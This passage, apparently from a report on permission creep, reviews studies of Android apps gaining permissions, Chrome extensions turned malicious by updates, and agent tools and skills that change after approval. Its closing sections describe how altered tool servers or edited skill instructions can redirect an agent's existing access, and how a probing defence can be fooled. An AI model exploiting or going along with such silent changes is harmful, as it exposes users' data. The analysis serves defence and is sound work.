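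Apps may eventually use some of the permissions they leave unused at first. Calciati (2017), in *How do Apps Evolve in Their Permission Requests?*, studied 227 apps with more than 14,000 releases and found that apps tended to request more permissions over time and that many newly requested permissions were initially unused. Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2018), in *What did Really Change with the new Release of the App?*, analyzed the code in 14,880 releases of 235 apps, each with at least 50 releases, from AndroZoo, a public archive of Android apps. They searched each release for new calls to functions that dangerous permissions protect, and checked when the app had first requested the relevant permission.

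The app had requested the permission in a release before the new call in 9,360 cases and in the same release in 1,047, so the permission came first about nine times as often. Calciati and colleagues found 88% of the new calls in libraries, which are code written by others that developers build into their apps.

Ordinary development would produce a lopsided ratio even if every developer requested each permission only when the app first needed it, so the ratio doesn't show that developers stockpile permissions for later. The apps had 63 releases on average. If a developer requests a permission in the tenth release, only calls added in that release count as simultaneous, while calls added in any of the next 53 count as later.

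Calciati and colleagues also traced routes by which an app could send data to the internet or save it to a file. Of the 202 new routes that began with data behind a dangerous permission, 170 were in apps that already held the permission, and only 30 involved a new permission. They found these routes by analysing code without running it, so some may never operate in practice. But the pattern suggests that apps often began doing more with personal data while their permissions stayed the same, a change that a permission list would not show.

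In the terms used for agents, an app's reachable access grew when it obtained the permission, and its use of that access grew afterward, sometimes many releases later. A study that counts permissions could therefore find that an app or agent became more intrusive months earlier than a study of its activity logs would.

Some apps may have gained permissions without offering users anything new in return. In the first version of their 2016 study, Taylor and Martinovic found that about 42% of apps that added dangerous permissions changed neither their store description nor their "What's New" notes. They consider this suspicious because developers like to advertise new features. They concede that it doesn't prove the apps had no new features, and developers may well neglect release notes for innocent reasons.

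### When removals overtook additions

Taylor and Martinovic (2017) conclude that apps are becoming more "permission-hungry". Apps did gain permissions over the full period of their data, but the quarterly figures show that the increase was tapering off.

| Quarter ending | Apps adding dangerous permissions | Apps removing them | Apps adding per app removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 2.15% | 1.04% | 2.1 |
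| September 2015 | 2.67% | 1.26% | 2.1 |
| December 2015 | 1.86% | 1.45% | 1.3 |
| March 2016 | 1.34% | 1.51% | 0.9 |
| June 2016 | 2.03% | 1.47% | 1.4 |
| September 2016 | 1.15% | 1.77% | 0.6 |

More than nine-tenths of the net growth (additions minus removals, summed across the rows) came in the first two quarters. Over the following year, additions and removals nearly cancelled out, and removals exceeded additions in two of the last three quarters. The averages of 1.87% and 1.42% are correct, but they don't reflect a stable tendency.

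Two quarters are too few to establish a lasting reversal, and whether additions exceeded removals in March 2016 depends on the sample. Among all updated apps, rather than only those present since 2014, additions still led by 11.4% to 9.5%. That gap had narrowed too, from 18.3% to 5.4% six months earlier. Android's switch to run-time permission requests in late 2015 may have influenced developers, but the timing alone can't establish that.

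Calciati and colleagues, citing earlier work by Calciati and Gorla, report that an app that drops a permission doesn't necessarily lose the corresponding function. A fall in the number of permissions could therefore overstate the fall in what apps can do.

### Evidence since 2019

More recent data are harder to interpret. Alkinoon, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps*, examined 5,028 apps from 2019 to 2023. They conclude that malicious apps have come to request fewer permissions, possibly to avoid detection, while benign apps request more. If the finding about malicious apps were right, permission counts would be a less reliable way to find dangerous software.

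The study can't show that any app gained or lost permissions, because it sampled different apps each year. It also included only apps still in Google Play at the time, which excludes malicious apps that Google had already removed. It labeled an app malicious if even one of more than 70 antivirus engines flagged it, so the malicious group probably includes some harmless apps.

The larger problem is that Alkinoon and colleagues compare raw counts, even though the number of malicious apps in which they found any permissions fell from 110 in 2019 to 33 in 2023. The number of these apps requesting precise location fell from 101 to 31, but the share requesting it went from 92% to 94%. Some other permissions did become less common, such as internet access, which fell from 79% to 61%.

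They also state that malicious apps had stopped requesting the camera by 2023. But their table has exactly ten non-zero entries for each group in each year, so a zero seems to mean only that a permission fell outside the top ten. The least common permission in the 2023 list appeared in 18 of the 33 apps, so as many as 18 (55%) could have requested the camera, compared with 45% in 2019.

The average number of permissions requested by malicious apps fell from 10.8 in 2019 to 5.1 in 2023 if apps in which the search found no permissions count as zero. If those apps are excluded, the average rose from 12.3 to 15.6. There were 15 of them among 125 malicious apps in 2019 and 68 among 101 in 2023. Alkinoon and colleagues state that these apps request no permissions, but their own table lists them as "Failed". They searched for permission names in reconstructed program code instead of checking the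 manifests, which would have settled the question. An app that disguises its code could defeat such a search.

The increase among benign apps is equally doubtful. Their totals rose partly because the sample grew. Excluding the failed cases, the average was about 14 permissions per app in every year from 2020 to 2023. The table behind this calculation covers fewer than half of the benign apps from 2019. The search method may also inflate the average. In every year, it found more benign apps requesting precise location than internet access, which is hard to believe of ordinary phone apps. The search may have picked up names of permissions that appear in library code but that the apps never declared.

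Other recent figures count only increases. *Investigating Software Developers' Challenges for Android Permissions in Stack Overflow* (2023) cites a case study of top apps by Almomani and Al Khayer, in which some apps used 73.3% more permissions in 2020 than five years earlier. Because that figure covers only some of the apps, it doesn't show how much a typical app changed. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) has the largest data set, covering 2013 to 2025. It reports that 17% of 2.24 million apps with several versions had gained permissions in groups they already used. This is good evidence that additions are widespread, but without a matching figure for removals it can't show a net increase.

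Permissions therefore rose strongly among popular free apps up to 2012 but only weakly across the store between 2014 and 2016, when two years of updates raised the average number per app by between 1% and 8%, depending on the study and the popularity of the apps. The rise had stalled by the end of that period, and the later data don't establish the direction of the trend. The argument from apps to agents depends only on the claim that many apps gained access through small updates, which is well supported. A forecast that access will keep rising, in apps or in agents, would require much better evidence.

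## Why phone users did not notice new permissions

The argument from apps to agents also assumes that people often missed the permissions their apps gained. They could miss one because they overlooked a request on the screen, or because Android granted the permission without showing them anything. Clearer or better-timed prompts can help only in the first case.

### Permission lists that few people read

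Older versions of Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app. To find out whether anyone read it, Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 choose and install apps on their own phones.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory study, four of 24 participants (17%) did so. Ten others knew about the permission list but ignored it, and the remaining ten did not know it existed. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the laboratory figure runs from 5% to 37%. The agreement between the two studies is still useful, because people can exaggerate their caution more easily in a survey than in front of a researcher.

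Understanding was also poor. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only eight of 302 got all three right. The test was strict, since a right answer had to include every correct option and no incorrect ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct option, so partial understanding was common. In one question about the permission to read text messages, none of the 54 respondents chose exactly the right options, but fewer than one in five wrongly thought it also let an app send messages.

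Felt and colleagues also asked the laboratory participants whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine of 25 answered correctly. Three of the four people whose app could send messages said it couldn't, and 11 of the other 21 thought theirs could, some because they assumed that another permission, such as internet access, covered it. To rule out an ability, a user has to know that it needs a separate permission, and Android had 134 permissions at the time. Someone who doesn't know whether an app can send messages is unlikely to notice when an update gives it that ability.

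Some participants had learned to ignore the list. Three of the ten who knew about it but didn't look at it said they used to check it. Another had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location, because so many did.

Five of the 25 participants paid at least some attention to permissions and could explain most of them. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing negative reviews, and six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. But reviews mainly help people decide whether to install an app, and are less likely to reach someone who already has the app and receives an update automatically.

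People may also use permission information more when it helps them choose between products. Android Developers' *Permissions and User Data*, an older Google guide, cites a study in which people choosing between two unbranded apps with the same functions were three times as likely to install the one with fewer permissions. An update doesn't give users two apps to compare.

### Prompts during use

A user who approves a permission usually approves every later use of it too. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent modified phones to 36 people for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests by apps for functions that permissions protect. During 75% of these requests, the user couldn't see the app and had no other sign that it was running.

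These were uses of permissions the apps already had, and many were harmless, such as checking whether the phone was online. But they show how little a user can learn about an app's access by watching the screen. Android's location icon, for instance, appeared in only 0.04% of cases where apps requested location data.

At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots taken when an app had made a sensitive request, such as one to read their location or text messages. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, most often because the request seemed unrelated to what the app did. Wijesekera and colleagues summarise this as participants wanting to block over a third of all requests. However, the researchers chose the screenshots to cover a wide range of apps and permissions, so the share may be different for requests as a whole. Blocking also had no consequences in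 the survey, while on a real phone it might have stopped the app from working.

Phones can't practically ask users about every sensitive request. Wijesekera and colleagues counted an average of 213 such requests an hour for each user, or about one every 17 seconds. Android 6 asks only the first time an app requests a permission, and the answer then covers later requests, even in different circumstances. Someone who lets a shopping app find the nearest branch may also be letting it check their location at night.

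Users do seem to pay some attention to prompts that appear during use. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days, recorded which prompts they accepted and refused, and asked for their reasons. They found that people were more likely to refuse a request they had not expected. A request that suddenly appears after an update may well be unexpected.

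### Developers who delayed the change

Some developers behaved as if they expected users to refuse permissions. Until 2018, Android let apps built with older development tools keep asking for all their permissions at installation instead of at run time, even on new phones. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) followed 13,599 popular apps from April 2016 to March 2018 to see which ones switched to run-time requests late.

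Apps with a higher ratio of dangerous to normal permissions tended to move later. Mayya and Viswanathan then classed a permission as essential if more than 75% of similar apps requested it, so location would be essential for a navigation app but the call log probably wouldn't. Only the non-essential permissions predicted delay. The researchers conclude that developers were deliberately holding on to access that users might refuse.

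A more innocent explanation is that an app with many permissions takes longer to convert, because developers have to write code to handle a refusal. Mayya and Viswanathan found that the same apps had not been slow to adopt Android 5, which still asked for all permissions at installation. This doesn't rule out the innocent explanation, because adopting Android 5 didn't require the extra code. The result for essential permissions is better evidence against it, since developers had to write the extra code for those as well. Even so, a permission that few similar apps request may support an unusual feature, so the late apps were not necessarily over-privileged.

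After apps moved, their non-essential dangerous permissions fell by about 6% compared with similar apps that had not moved, while essential ones did not change significantly. The possibility that users would refuse therefore seems to have restrained developers a little. But it can only do so if users get a prompt, and many updates don't trigger one.

### Updates that produce no prompt

Akanji and colleagues illustrate the effect of asking once per permission group with an app that handles login codes:

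1. The app asks to read text messages so that it can pick up one-time codes.
2. The user agrees, and Android treats the SMS group as approved.
3. The developer releases an update whose manifest also lists the permission to send text messages.
4. Sending belongs to the same group, so Android grants the permission without a prompt.

If a criminal later takes over the app, it can send messages to premium-rate numbers at the user's expense, even if the user read the original prompt carefully and made a sensible decision. In the conference company, the office manager at least had to decide in February whether the agent could send email. Under Android's rule, letting the agent read the mailbox in January would also have let it send email.

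Google introduced a similar rule for automatic updates in 2014, before run-time prompts existed. Google explained that people with automatic updates would not have to review new permissions in a group they had already accepted (The Hacker News, 2014). According to SC Magazine, a Reddit user tested the rule by publishing an app and then adding permissions to make calls and send text messages. The update went through without the user's approval. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner warned that an app with access to the camera could add the microphone in the same way, and advised people who disliked this to turn off automatic updates, which would also delay security fixes.

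Google groups permissions to limit prompt fatigue. It says that groups reduce the number of dialogs when an app makes closely related requests, and the older Android Developers guide says they keep complex and technical requests from overwhelming users. The same worry shaped the original design, which asked for permissions at installation. Felt and colleagues quote early Android documentation that defended this design on the grounds that "over-prompting" would lead people to say "OK" to any dialog.

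The participants who had stopped reading permission lists suggest that Google was right to worry. But Android groups permissions by subject, and permissions in the same group can carry very different risks. An app that reads text messages can expose a secret, while one that sends them can spend the user's money or impersonate the user.

Google's *SMS and Call Log Permissions* policy now lets an app on Google Play request these permissions only if it is the phone's default app for messages, calls or assistance. Most login apps on Google Play therefore couldn't follow the four steps above today, although the policy doesn't cover apps from other sources. Akanji and colleagues report that additions in the SMS and call-log groups had fallen to 155 by 2020, 80% below the 2017 level.

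### How many apps gained permissions silently

*Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,865,553 app releases and found that about 17% of apps had at least once requested a new dangerous permission that Android would grant without asking the user. The apps used more than 56% of these permissions, and most of the apps' descriptions didn't explain why. The researchers also inspected some apps by hand and found leaked data, including locations, contacts and call histories.

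Akanji and colleagues repeated the exercise with more recent data. Their figure of 17% (381,026 of 2,244,575 apps) comes from comparing the manifests of successive versions. They also tested the mechanism on phones running Android 16. For each of the nine groups of dangerous permissions, they installed an app, approved one permission and then updated the app to add another. Android granted the added permission without a prompt in all nine groups. This is good evidence that the mechanism still works, though pairs of permissions they didn't test might behave differently.

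Android 17 came out in June 2026, after these tests. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17* quotes a Google executive describing a continuing shift toward temporary access to user-selected data. If developers adopt this approach, apps will have less ongoing access that an update could extend.

The 17% figure probably overstates how many apps gained access silently. A manifest doesn't show whether a user approved the first permission in the group, and without that approval Android would still show the prompt. Also, for 22.77% of the apps with additions, the two versions came from different app markets, so they may be regional variants rather than successive updates. Leaving out these apps would reduce the share to about 13%. Akanji and colleagues found the same pattern among apps from Google Play alone, so mixed markets don't explain the whole result.

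Akanji and colleagues count 928,452 permission additions, but many of them probably gave the app little new access.

| What the app had, and what it added | Additions counted | Share of total | Probable gain in access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to file storage, then reading from it | 177,685 | 19% | Little |
| Access to file storage, then photos, video or audio | at least 386,890 | 42% | Often little |
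| Precise location, then approximate location | 47,818 | 5% | Little |
| Location, then location in the background | 68,790 | 7% | Tracking while the app is not in use |
| Reading text messages, then sending them | 1,057 | 0.1% | Sending messages |

Felt and colleagues' quiz already treated reading other apps' files as part of the permission to write to storage. The additions for photos, video and audio arose because Android 13 replaced the old permission to read files with a separate permission for each of these in 2022, so an app that merely kept its existing access could appear to gain three permissions. Together, the storage and approximate location additions in the table make up about two-thirds of the total. Permission to send text messages is the clearest example of a dangerous addition, but also one of the rarest.

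Akanji and colleagues also seem to count some additions twice. They list 35,339 cases in which an app with precise location added background location, and 33,451 in which an app with approximate location did so. Many apps have both kinds of location access, and the two counts are close, which suggests that a single addition often appears in both. If so, their average of 2.44 additions per expanding app is too high.

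The 2020 study and the newer one both arrive at about 17%. Akanji and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism has persisted, although they call the comparison approximate. The separate permissions for photos, video and audio did not exist in 2020, so the newer figure might be lower without them. The phone tests are better evidence that the mechanism has persisted.

### Did silent additions become rarer?

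Akanji and colleagues conclude that fewer apps now gain permissions within a group, but that those that do add more. The number of such apps peaked at about 22,000 in 2016 and fell to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. Over the same period, their average number of additions rose from less than two to more than 3.5.

The yearly numbers are too low to fit the total. Akanji and colleagues describe them as the number of different apps with at least one addition in each year, sorted by release date. An app with additions in two years would count in both, so the yearly numbers should add up to at least the reported total of 381,026 apps. But the data cover 13 years, and even if every year had matched the peak, the sum would be only 286,000.

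The gap is clearer for the photo, video and audio permissions. Apps can't have gained these before 2022, and the study counts at least 386,890 such additions. But the yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 allow for only about 30,000 additions of any kind. Additions in 2025 can't make up the difference if 2016 was the peak year.

The yearly figures therefore seem to cover only part of the data, perhaps the apps with a usable release date. Akanji and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. If usable dates are scarcer among recent apps, the decline since 2016 could be an artefact of the missing dates, so we can't safely conclude that silent additions have become rare. The increase in additions per app is easier to explain, since replacing one file permission with three would raise the average without giving apps any more access.

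### Silent additions and malware

A permission that needs no prompt should appeal to malicious developers. Akanji and colleagues tested this by comparing how common malware was among apps with and without silent additions. They counted an app as malware if at least 20 antivirus engines had flagged one of its versions. Malware made up 1.63% of the apps with silent additions, compared with 1.29% of all the apps with several versions. The odds of having a silent addition were 1.35 times as high for malware as for other apps.

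Most of this difference disappeared among apps with similar numbers of permissions. An app with many permissions has more approved groups in which to add another, and adjusting for this reduced the odds ratio to an average of 1.05. Malware was more likely to have expanded among apps with at least 24 permissions (odds ratio 2.06), but less likely in the three groups of apps with fewer permissions (0.70 to 0.93).

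The comparison also doesn't adjust for the number of versions. An app with many versions has more chances to add a permission, and antivirus engines have more chances to flag it. Silent additions are therefore a poor sign of malware overall, but they may be a better sign within particular permission groups. For example, antivirus engines had flagged 72.6% of the 5,361 apps that expanded within the SMS group.

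### A notice after each update

Akanji and colleagues also built an app that tells the user about silent additions. It saves a list of each app's permissions and compares it with the new manifest after every update. If a new permission belongs to a group the app already had, the user gets a notification with a link to the app's settings. This requires no change to Android.

In a 96-day test on one phone with 214 apps, 13 apps (about 6%) gained a total of 23 permissions, and Android showed the user none of these additions. Three of the 13 apps had more than a billion installations each. One phone can't establish a typical rate, but the result suggests that silent additions are still common enough for an ordinary user to encounter.

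The trial is also relevant to Google's argument about prompt fatigue. The phone's owner would have received about one notice every four days. Akanji and colleagues estimate that someone with 80 apps would get about 1.5 notices a week if every app added one permission a year. This is a small burden compared with the messages and alerts most people receive, and Google could reduce it further by not sending notices for added permissions that give an app no new access.

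It is less clear whether people would read the notices. Akanji and colleagues measured how often notices appeared, but not how users responded. In Felt and colleagues' study, ten of the 24 participants had never noticed a page they passed through every time they installed an app. A notice also arrives after Android has granted the permission, and a user who objects may have to switch off the whole group of permissions, including the one they meant to give.

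## Browser extensions that changed after they were reviewed

A notice about each new permission, like the one Akanji and colleagues built for Android, helps only if a program needs new permissions to do something new, and many browser extensions don't. An extension that can read every page its user opens can start copying those pages to a stranger's server without changing its manifest. Google reviews updates to Chrome extensions, and Chrome is stricter than Android about asking users to approve more access, but attackers have repeatedly got harmful updates past both safeguards.

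### When Chrome asks the user again

The address patterns in an extension's manifest can cover one site or all sites. Named permissions give access to browser functions, such as cookies or the browsing history, and developers can make some of these permissions optional and request them later. The activeTab permission gives an extension a lease, meaning access that ends by itself, on the page the user is on. Chrome withdraws this access when the user closes the tab or moves to another page.

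According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, an update that adds a permission with a warning disables the extension until the user accepts. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, written for programmers on the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the exact test. Chrome compares the warnings for what the user has already granted with the warnings for what the new version requests. It doesn't compare the permissions themselves, so several kinds of update go through without a prompt.

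| Change in the update | What Chrome does |
|---|---|
| Adds a permission with a new warning | Disables the extension until the user accepts |
| Adds a permission without a warning, such as storage | Updates without a prompt |
| Adds a permission that an existing one covers, such as the most visited sites for an extension that can read the whole history | Updates without a prompt |
| Restores a permission the user granted to an earlier version | Updates without a prompt |
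| Adds an optional permission | Updates without a prompt, then asks when the extension requests the permission |
| Changes only the code | Updates without a prompt |

Chrome keeps a record of every permission the user has granted and not revoked, even after the extension stops requesting it. A developer can therefore drop a permission in version 2 and restore it in version 3, and nobody who installed version 1 will see a prompt. A researcher comparing manifests would correctly record version 2 as a reduction in access, but the developer could reverse it at any time.

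Chrome's rule is still much tighter than Android's permission groups, which let an app that reads text messages start sending them without a new prompt. Chrome skips the prompt only if the user has already accepted access at least as broad or if Chromium's developers consider the new permission relatively harmless. Lobanov (2025) asked in *Extension new permissions* whether every added permission would cause a prompt, and Oliver Dunk, who works on Chrome, confirmed the exception for users who have already approved wider access.

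A permission that is harmless alone can enable harmful code. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) describes two extensions with identical code, only one of which was malicious. The other lacked two permissions, activeTab and one for running scripts, so the harmful part of its code couldn't work. A small change to the manifest could have activated that code, and activeTab doesn't trigger a warning.

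### Broad access from the first version

Developers can lose users when an update asks for more permissions, as Maddock describes in *Losing 50000 Chrome extension users*. Many of the people who left had probably stopped using the extension long before and only remembered it when the prompt appeared. If so, the prompt removed a lot of stale access, which is good for users, but a developer may still see the loss as a penalty for asking late. Maddock also found the available permission far too broad. The update only needed to allow pop-up windows on a website, but the permission for this also covered location, the microphone and the camera.

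Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) point out in *You've Changed* that a developer can avoid the penalty by requesting every permission in the first version. Chrome's strictness about later additions may therefore encourage developers to request more than they need at the start. An extension with access to all sites will rarely need to request more access. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* warns that such an extension can collect browsing history, hijack searches, take data from banking sites and harvest passwords.

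HoverZoom, which enlarged images on web pages, is an early example of an extension that changed how it used its access. In 2013 it began stealing user data and altering links to Amazon so that somebody else earned a commission on purchases. An extension has to read and modify pages to enlarge their images, and the same access lets it rewrite links, so the number of permissions HoverZoom held could have stayed the same throughout. Calciati and colleagues found a similar pattern in Android apps.

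An extension's behaviour can also change without an update if the extension loads part of its code from a website. In *An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions*, Guan (2025) collected 36,324 extensions, followed 18,890 of them for six months, and found 33 cases in which an outsider could have manipulated remotely loaded code. The newest manifest format requires developers to put all resources inside the package, but Hsu and colleagues report that almost 62% of extensions still used the previous format in July 2023.

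An update can be harmful even when it changes almost nothing. Extensions can run code whenever they update, and *Time Is of the Essence* (Olsson, 2026) found attackers publishing frequent, nearly empty updates to trigger code that sent users to websites the attackers controlled. Someone comparing each version with the last would have found little to examine. Olsson discovered the campaign by searching for extensions with similar update patterns between 2022 and 2025. It involved 146 extensions, 65 of them previously unreported, with over two million users.

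### Harmful updates across the store

Pantelaios and colleagues collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 Chrome extensions from January 2014 to April 2020. They looked for extensions whose ratings suddenly fell and whose reviews contained words such as "malware". They read the code of the most suspicious ones by hand and identified 45 that had turned malicious. They then searched the whole collection for updates that added similar combinations of sensitive functions, and found another 143 malicious extensions.

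These 143 are less than 0.1% of the extensions in the collection, but that isn't an estimate of how common malicious updates were. The initial search could use only the 2,256 extensions with at least 50 reviews, and the later search could find only updates that resembled the ones users had complained about. About 57% of the extensions also had just one version, so no update could have turned them malicious.

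Only nine of the 143 extensions had comments from real users that suggested a problem. Malicious versions stayed online for 99 days on average, but they were split between those that disappeared within a week and those that lasted for months. The eventual average was probably higher, because 64 of the extensions were still available when the researchers finished.

Hsu and colleagues studied the store from July 2020 to early 2023, using a commercial archive of its daily contents. Google had removed 10,426 extensions that contained malware, on average 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues call this a lower bound on the time users were at risk, because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. This is true of many extensions, but one that downloads instructions from a server can turn malicious after its last update, and counting from that update then overstates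 how long users were at risk.

Ratings did not help identify the malicious extensions either. About half had no ratings, and the median score of the rest was almost exactly five out of five, the same as for benign extensions.

Malicious extensions had a median of four permissions for browser functions, compared with one for benign extensions. However, the two groups mostly requested the same kinds of function, so the permissions wouldn't have separated them. Benign extensions commonly requested access to every site, while malicious ones more often listed many separate Google addresses. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the malicious extensions' developers wanted to avoid the closer review given to extensions that request access to every site. They also warn that large families of copied extensions skew these comparisons, such as one family of 1,130 harmful extensions that had the same long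 list of Google addresses.

Both studies focus on harmful extensions and poor maintenance, so they don't give a rate of permission growth to compare with Android's. They are better evidence that people fail to notice when an extension changes than that its access usually grows.

### A stolen account and a patient publisher

In 2018, attackers took over the developer account of MEGA, a file-sharing service, and published an update to its extension that stole the keys to users' cryptocurrency wallets. In December 2024, a similar attack hit Cyberhaven, which sells software for preventing data leaks.

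Cyberhaven says a phishing attack on 24 December gave the attacker an employee's login for the Chrome Web Store. The attacker used it to publish version 24.10.4 of the company's extension, which reached users automatically early the next day. According to RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions*, this version sent the attacker's server cookies and session tokens, which can let an attacker into an account without a password. Cyber Security News reports that the server was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December until 2:50 a.m. on 26 December. Cyberhaven's security team discovered the attack at 11:54 p.m. on 25 December, more than 22 hours after the server became active, and removed the malicious version within an hour.

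Cyberhaven says in its *Final analysis* (2025) that an outside investigation by Booz Allen Hamilton confirmed its initial technical findings. TechTarget reports that Cyberhaven believes the attacker mainly wanted Facebook advertising accounts, not its customers' company secrets. SecurityWeek's *Cyberhaven Chrome Extension Hack Linked to Widening Supply Chain Campaign* connects the attack to a campaign that hit at least 29 extensions over a year and a half. Chrome would have disabled the extension if the update had needed a new warning, so the update's automatic spread suggests that the attacker needed no more access than the extension already had.

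The ShadyPanda campaign took much longer to come to light. Koi Security reported it in December 2025 and traced it back to 2018. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) describes a group that spent years publishing seemingly legitimate extensions before using updates to turn them into spyware. The publisher was the attacker from the beginning, so it didn't need to steal an account or buy an extension.

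The first malicious activity came in 2023, according to Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions*. eSecurity Planet's *4.3M Users Exposed in ShadyPanda's Long-Running Browser Hack* says that extensions posing as wallpapers and simple tools collected browsing data and added commission codes to shopping sites. More serious updates followed in mid-2024. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025) notes that Google had earlier validated Clean Master, one of the best-known extensions, as safe. Malwarebytes' *"Sleeper" browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* says that the new code checked a server for instructions every hour, downloaded whatever program it found there and ran it with full access to the browser's functions.

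The total of 4.3 million users combines two groups. About 300,000 had one of five extensions that included Clean Master, and the other 4 million had one of five extensions for Microsoft's Edge browser. The hourly downloads may therefore not have affected everyone. Google removed the Chrome extensions, but Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware* reports that at least five extensions with four million users were still collecting data on 1 December 2025, nearly a year and a half after the mid-2024 updates.

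The difference between 22 hours and a year and a half is probably due in part to who was watching the extensions. Cyberhaven had a security team and a strong incentive to protect its own product. ShadyPanda's extensions had no honest owner who might notice an unauthorised version, so detection depended on the stores, users and outside researchers.

### What reviewers could have seen

Google's *Check on your review status* says every new version goes through automated review and some also get manual review. Google examines a submission more closely if the developer or extension is new, if it requests dangerous permissions, or if the code has changed significantly. A small update to an established extension might meet none of these conditions if it requests no new permissions.

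There may have been nothing wrong with Clean Master when reviewers looked at it in its early years, because the publisher hadn't yet added the harmful code. The 2024 update gave reviewers a better chance to catch the problem. They couldn't have known what the extension would download in future, but they could have seen that it could download and run arbitrary programs. In Cyberhaven's case, they could have noticed that the extension sent users' data to a new destination, though this may be harder to recognise as theft in a security product, which can have good reasons to handle sensitive information.

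Google also periodically re-reviews published extensions, but it seems to have missed some easy links between them. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, even though none had changed in the meantime. Reviewers could have found the others at once if they had searched for copies of the script after the first removal.

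Google has since required developers to tell users if they change how they handle data after installation, with enforcement from 1 August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). This should help with honest developers whose plans change, but someone like ShadyPanda's publisher would presumably ignore it. Bay (2026) says in *Chrome Web Store updates* that ratings will also give more weight to recent reviews. That would make a sudden drop easier to see, although users gave few such warnings in the older data.

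### Agent tools that change after approval

Servers that offer tools to agents under the Model Context Protocol can change after a company approves them, as extensions can, and users may be less likely to notice. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems, states that the software connecting agents to servers doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the protocol's public registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had made what Kraishan calls a silent change, keeping their identifiers while their meaning or destination changed. The most worrying group is the 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine,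 but users can't tell a routine move from a takeover by looking at the registry.

The other figures are less alarming than they sound. Any rewritten description counts as a silent change, even if the developer only corrected a typo. The share of servers that changed also excludes those with only one version, and including them lowers it from 51% to 21%. Kraishan adds that the median server that changed did so on the day it appeared, so a user's review at installation would already be out of date. But in many of those cases developers were probably correcting a new listing, and a user who installs the server months later reviews the corrected version.

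Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days from the end of April. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. If each day's changes had fallen on servers at random, about 36% of entries would have changed in a month. The actual figure was about a third of that because a few servers changed repeatedly, while three-quarters never changed during the study.

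Bharti's closest evidence of accumulation comes from 861 servers whose descriptions state how many tools they offer. The stated number rose 248 times and fell 17 times, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. That ratio is much more lopsided than any in the Android studies, but publishers have much more reason to advertise new tools than to mention lost ones. An extra tool also may not give an agent any new permission.

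Neither registry study could observe what the tools did, because the registry doesn't record their definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of servers' original tools and removed another 22.1%. The samples differ, but this suggests that tools change more than their listings do.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour directly by recording how 59 tools on 16 real servers responded to a set of requests, and repeating the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though the researchers had fixed the software version. The sample is small, and a different response may have an innocent cause, such as a change in another service the tool relies on. But the result confirms that approving a particular version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour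 later.

Chen and colleagues propose repeating such tests before an agent uses a tool and refusing the tool if its answers have changed. In a trial of 16 tasks using tools they had secretly altered, this reduced the number of tasks with corrupted information from 15 to 9. The agent completed as many tasks with the check as without it, so a user who looked only at whether tasks were completed would have missed the corruption. The method can't detect a tool that gives the right answers while also sending data elsewhere, so a tool altered the way Cyberhaven's extension was could pass.

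### Skills and the cost of asking again

Skills add a further difficulty because editing a few sentences of a skill's instructions can change what an agent does with its existing permissions, and the edit may look like an improvement to the documentation. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the history of 3,159 skills and found that 60% of those that changed ended up longer. This isn't evidence of permission creep, since longer instructions don't imply more access. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) notes that earlier research, including work on security, mostly treated skills as fixed.

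Users often can't check whether a skill has changed since they approved it. In *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), only one marketplace, ClawHub, provided version information. Most of the software-engineering skills there had never been updated, but one had 72 versions.

The conference company could face this problem without granting its agent any new permissions. Suppose the agent edits the calendar through an outside tool that the company approved in March, and in August the tool's publisher starts copying attendees' names to another server. The agent would still have five permissions, so a rule like Chrome's would not trigger a prompt.

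The company could instead require fresh approval whenever a tool changes. Kraishan recommends this when a server moves to a new host, and Bharti recommends that security scanners recheck a server whenever its description changes. At the rates Bharti measured, a company with ten typical servers would get about one request every seven weeks if it required approval only for new descriptions, or about one a week if it required approval for any change to the registry entry, which is few enough for someone to read. But the calendar tool's publisher could change the tool without changing its entry, so the company would also have to monitor the tool's code and where it sends data.

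## Do people give agents more access as they keep using them?

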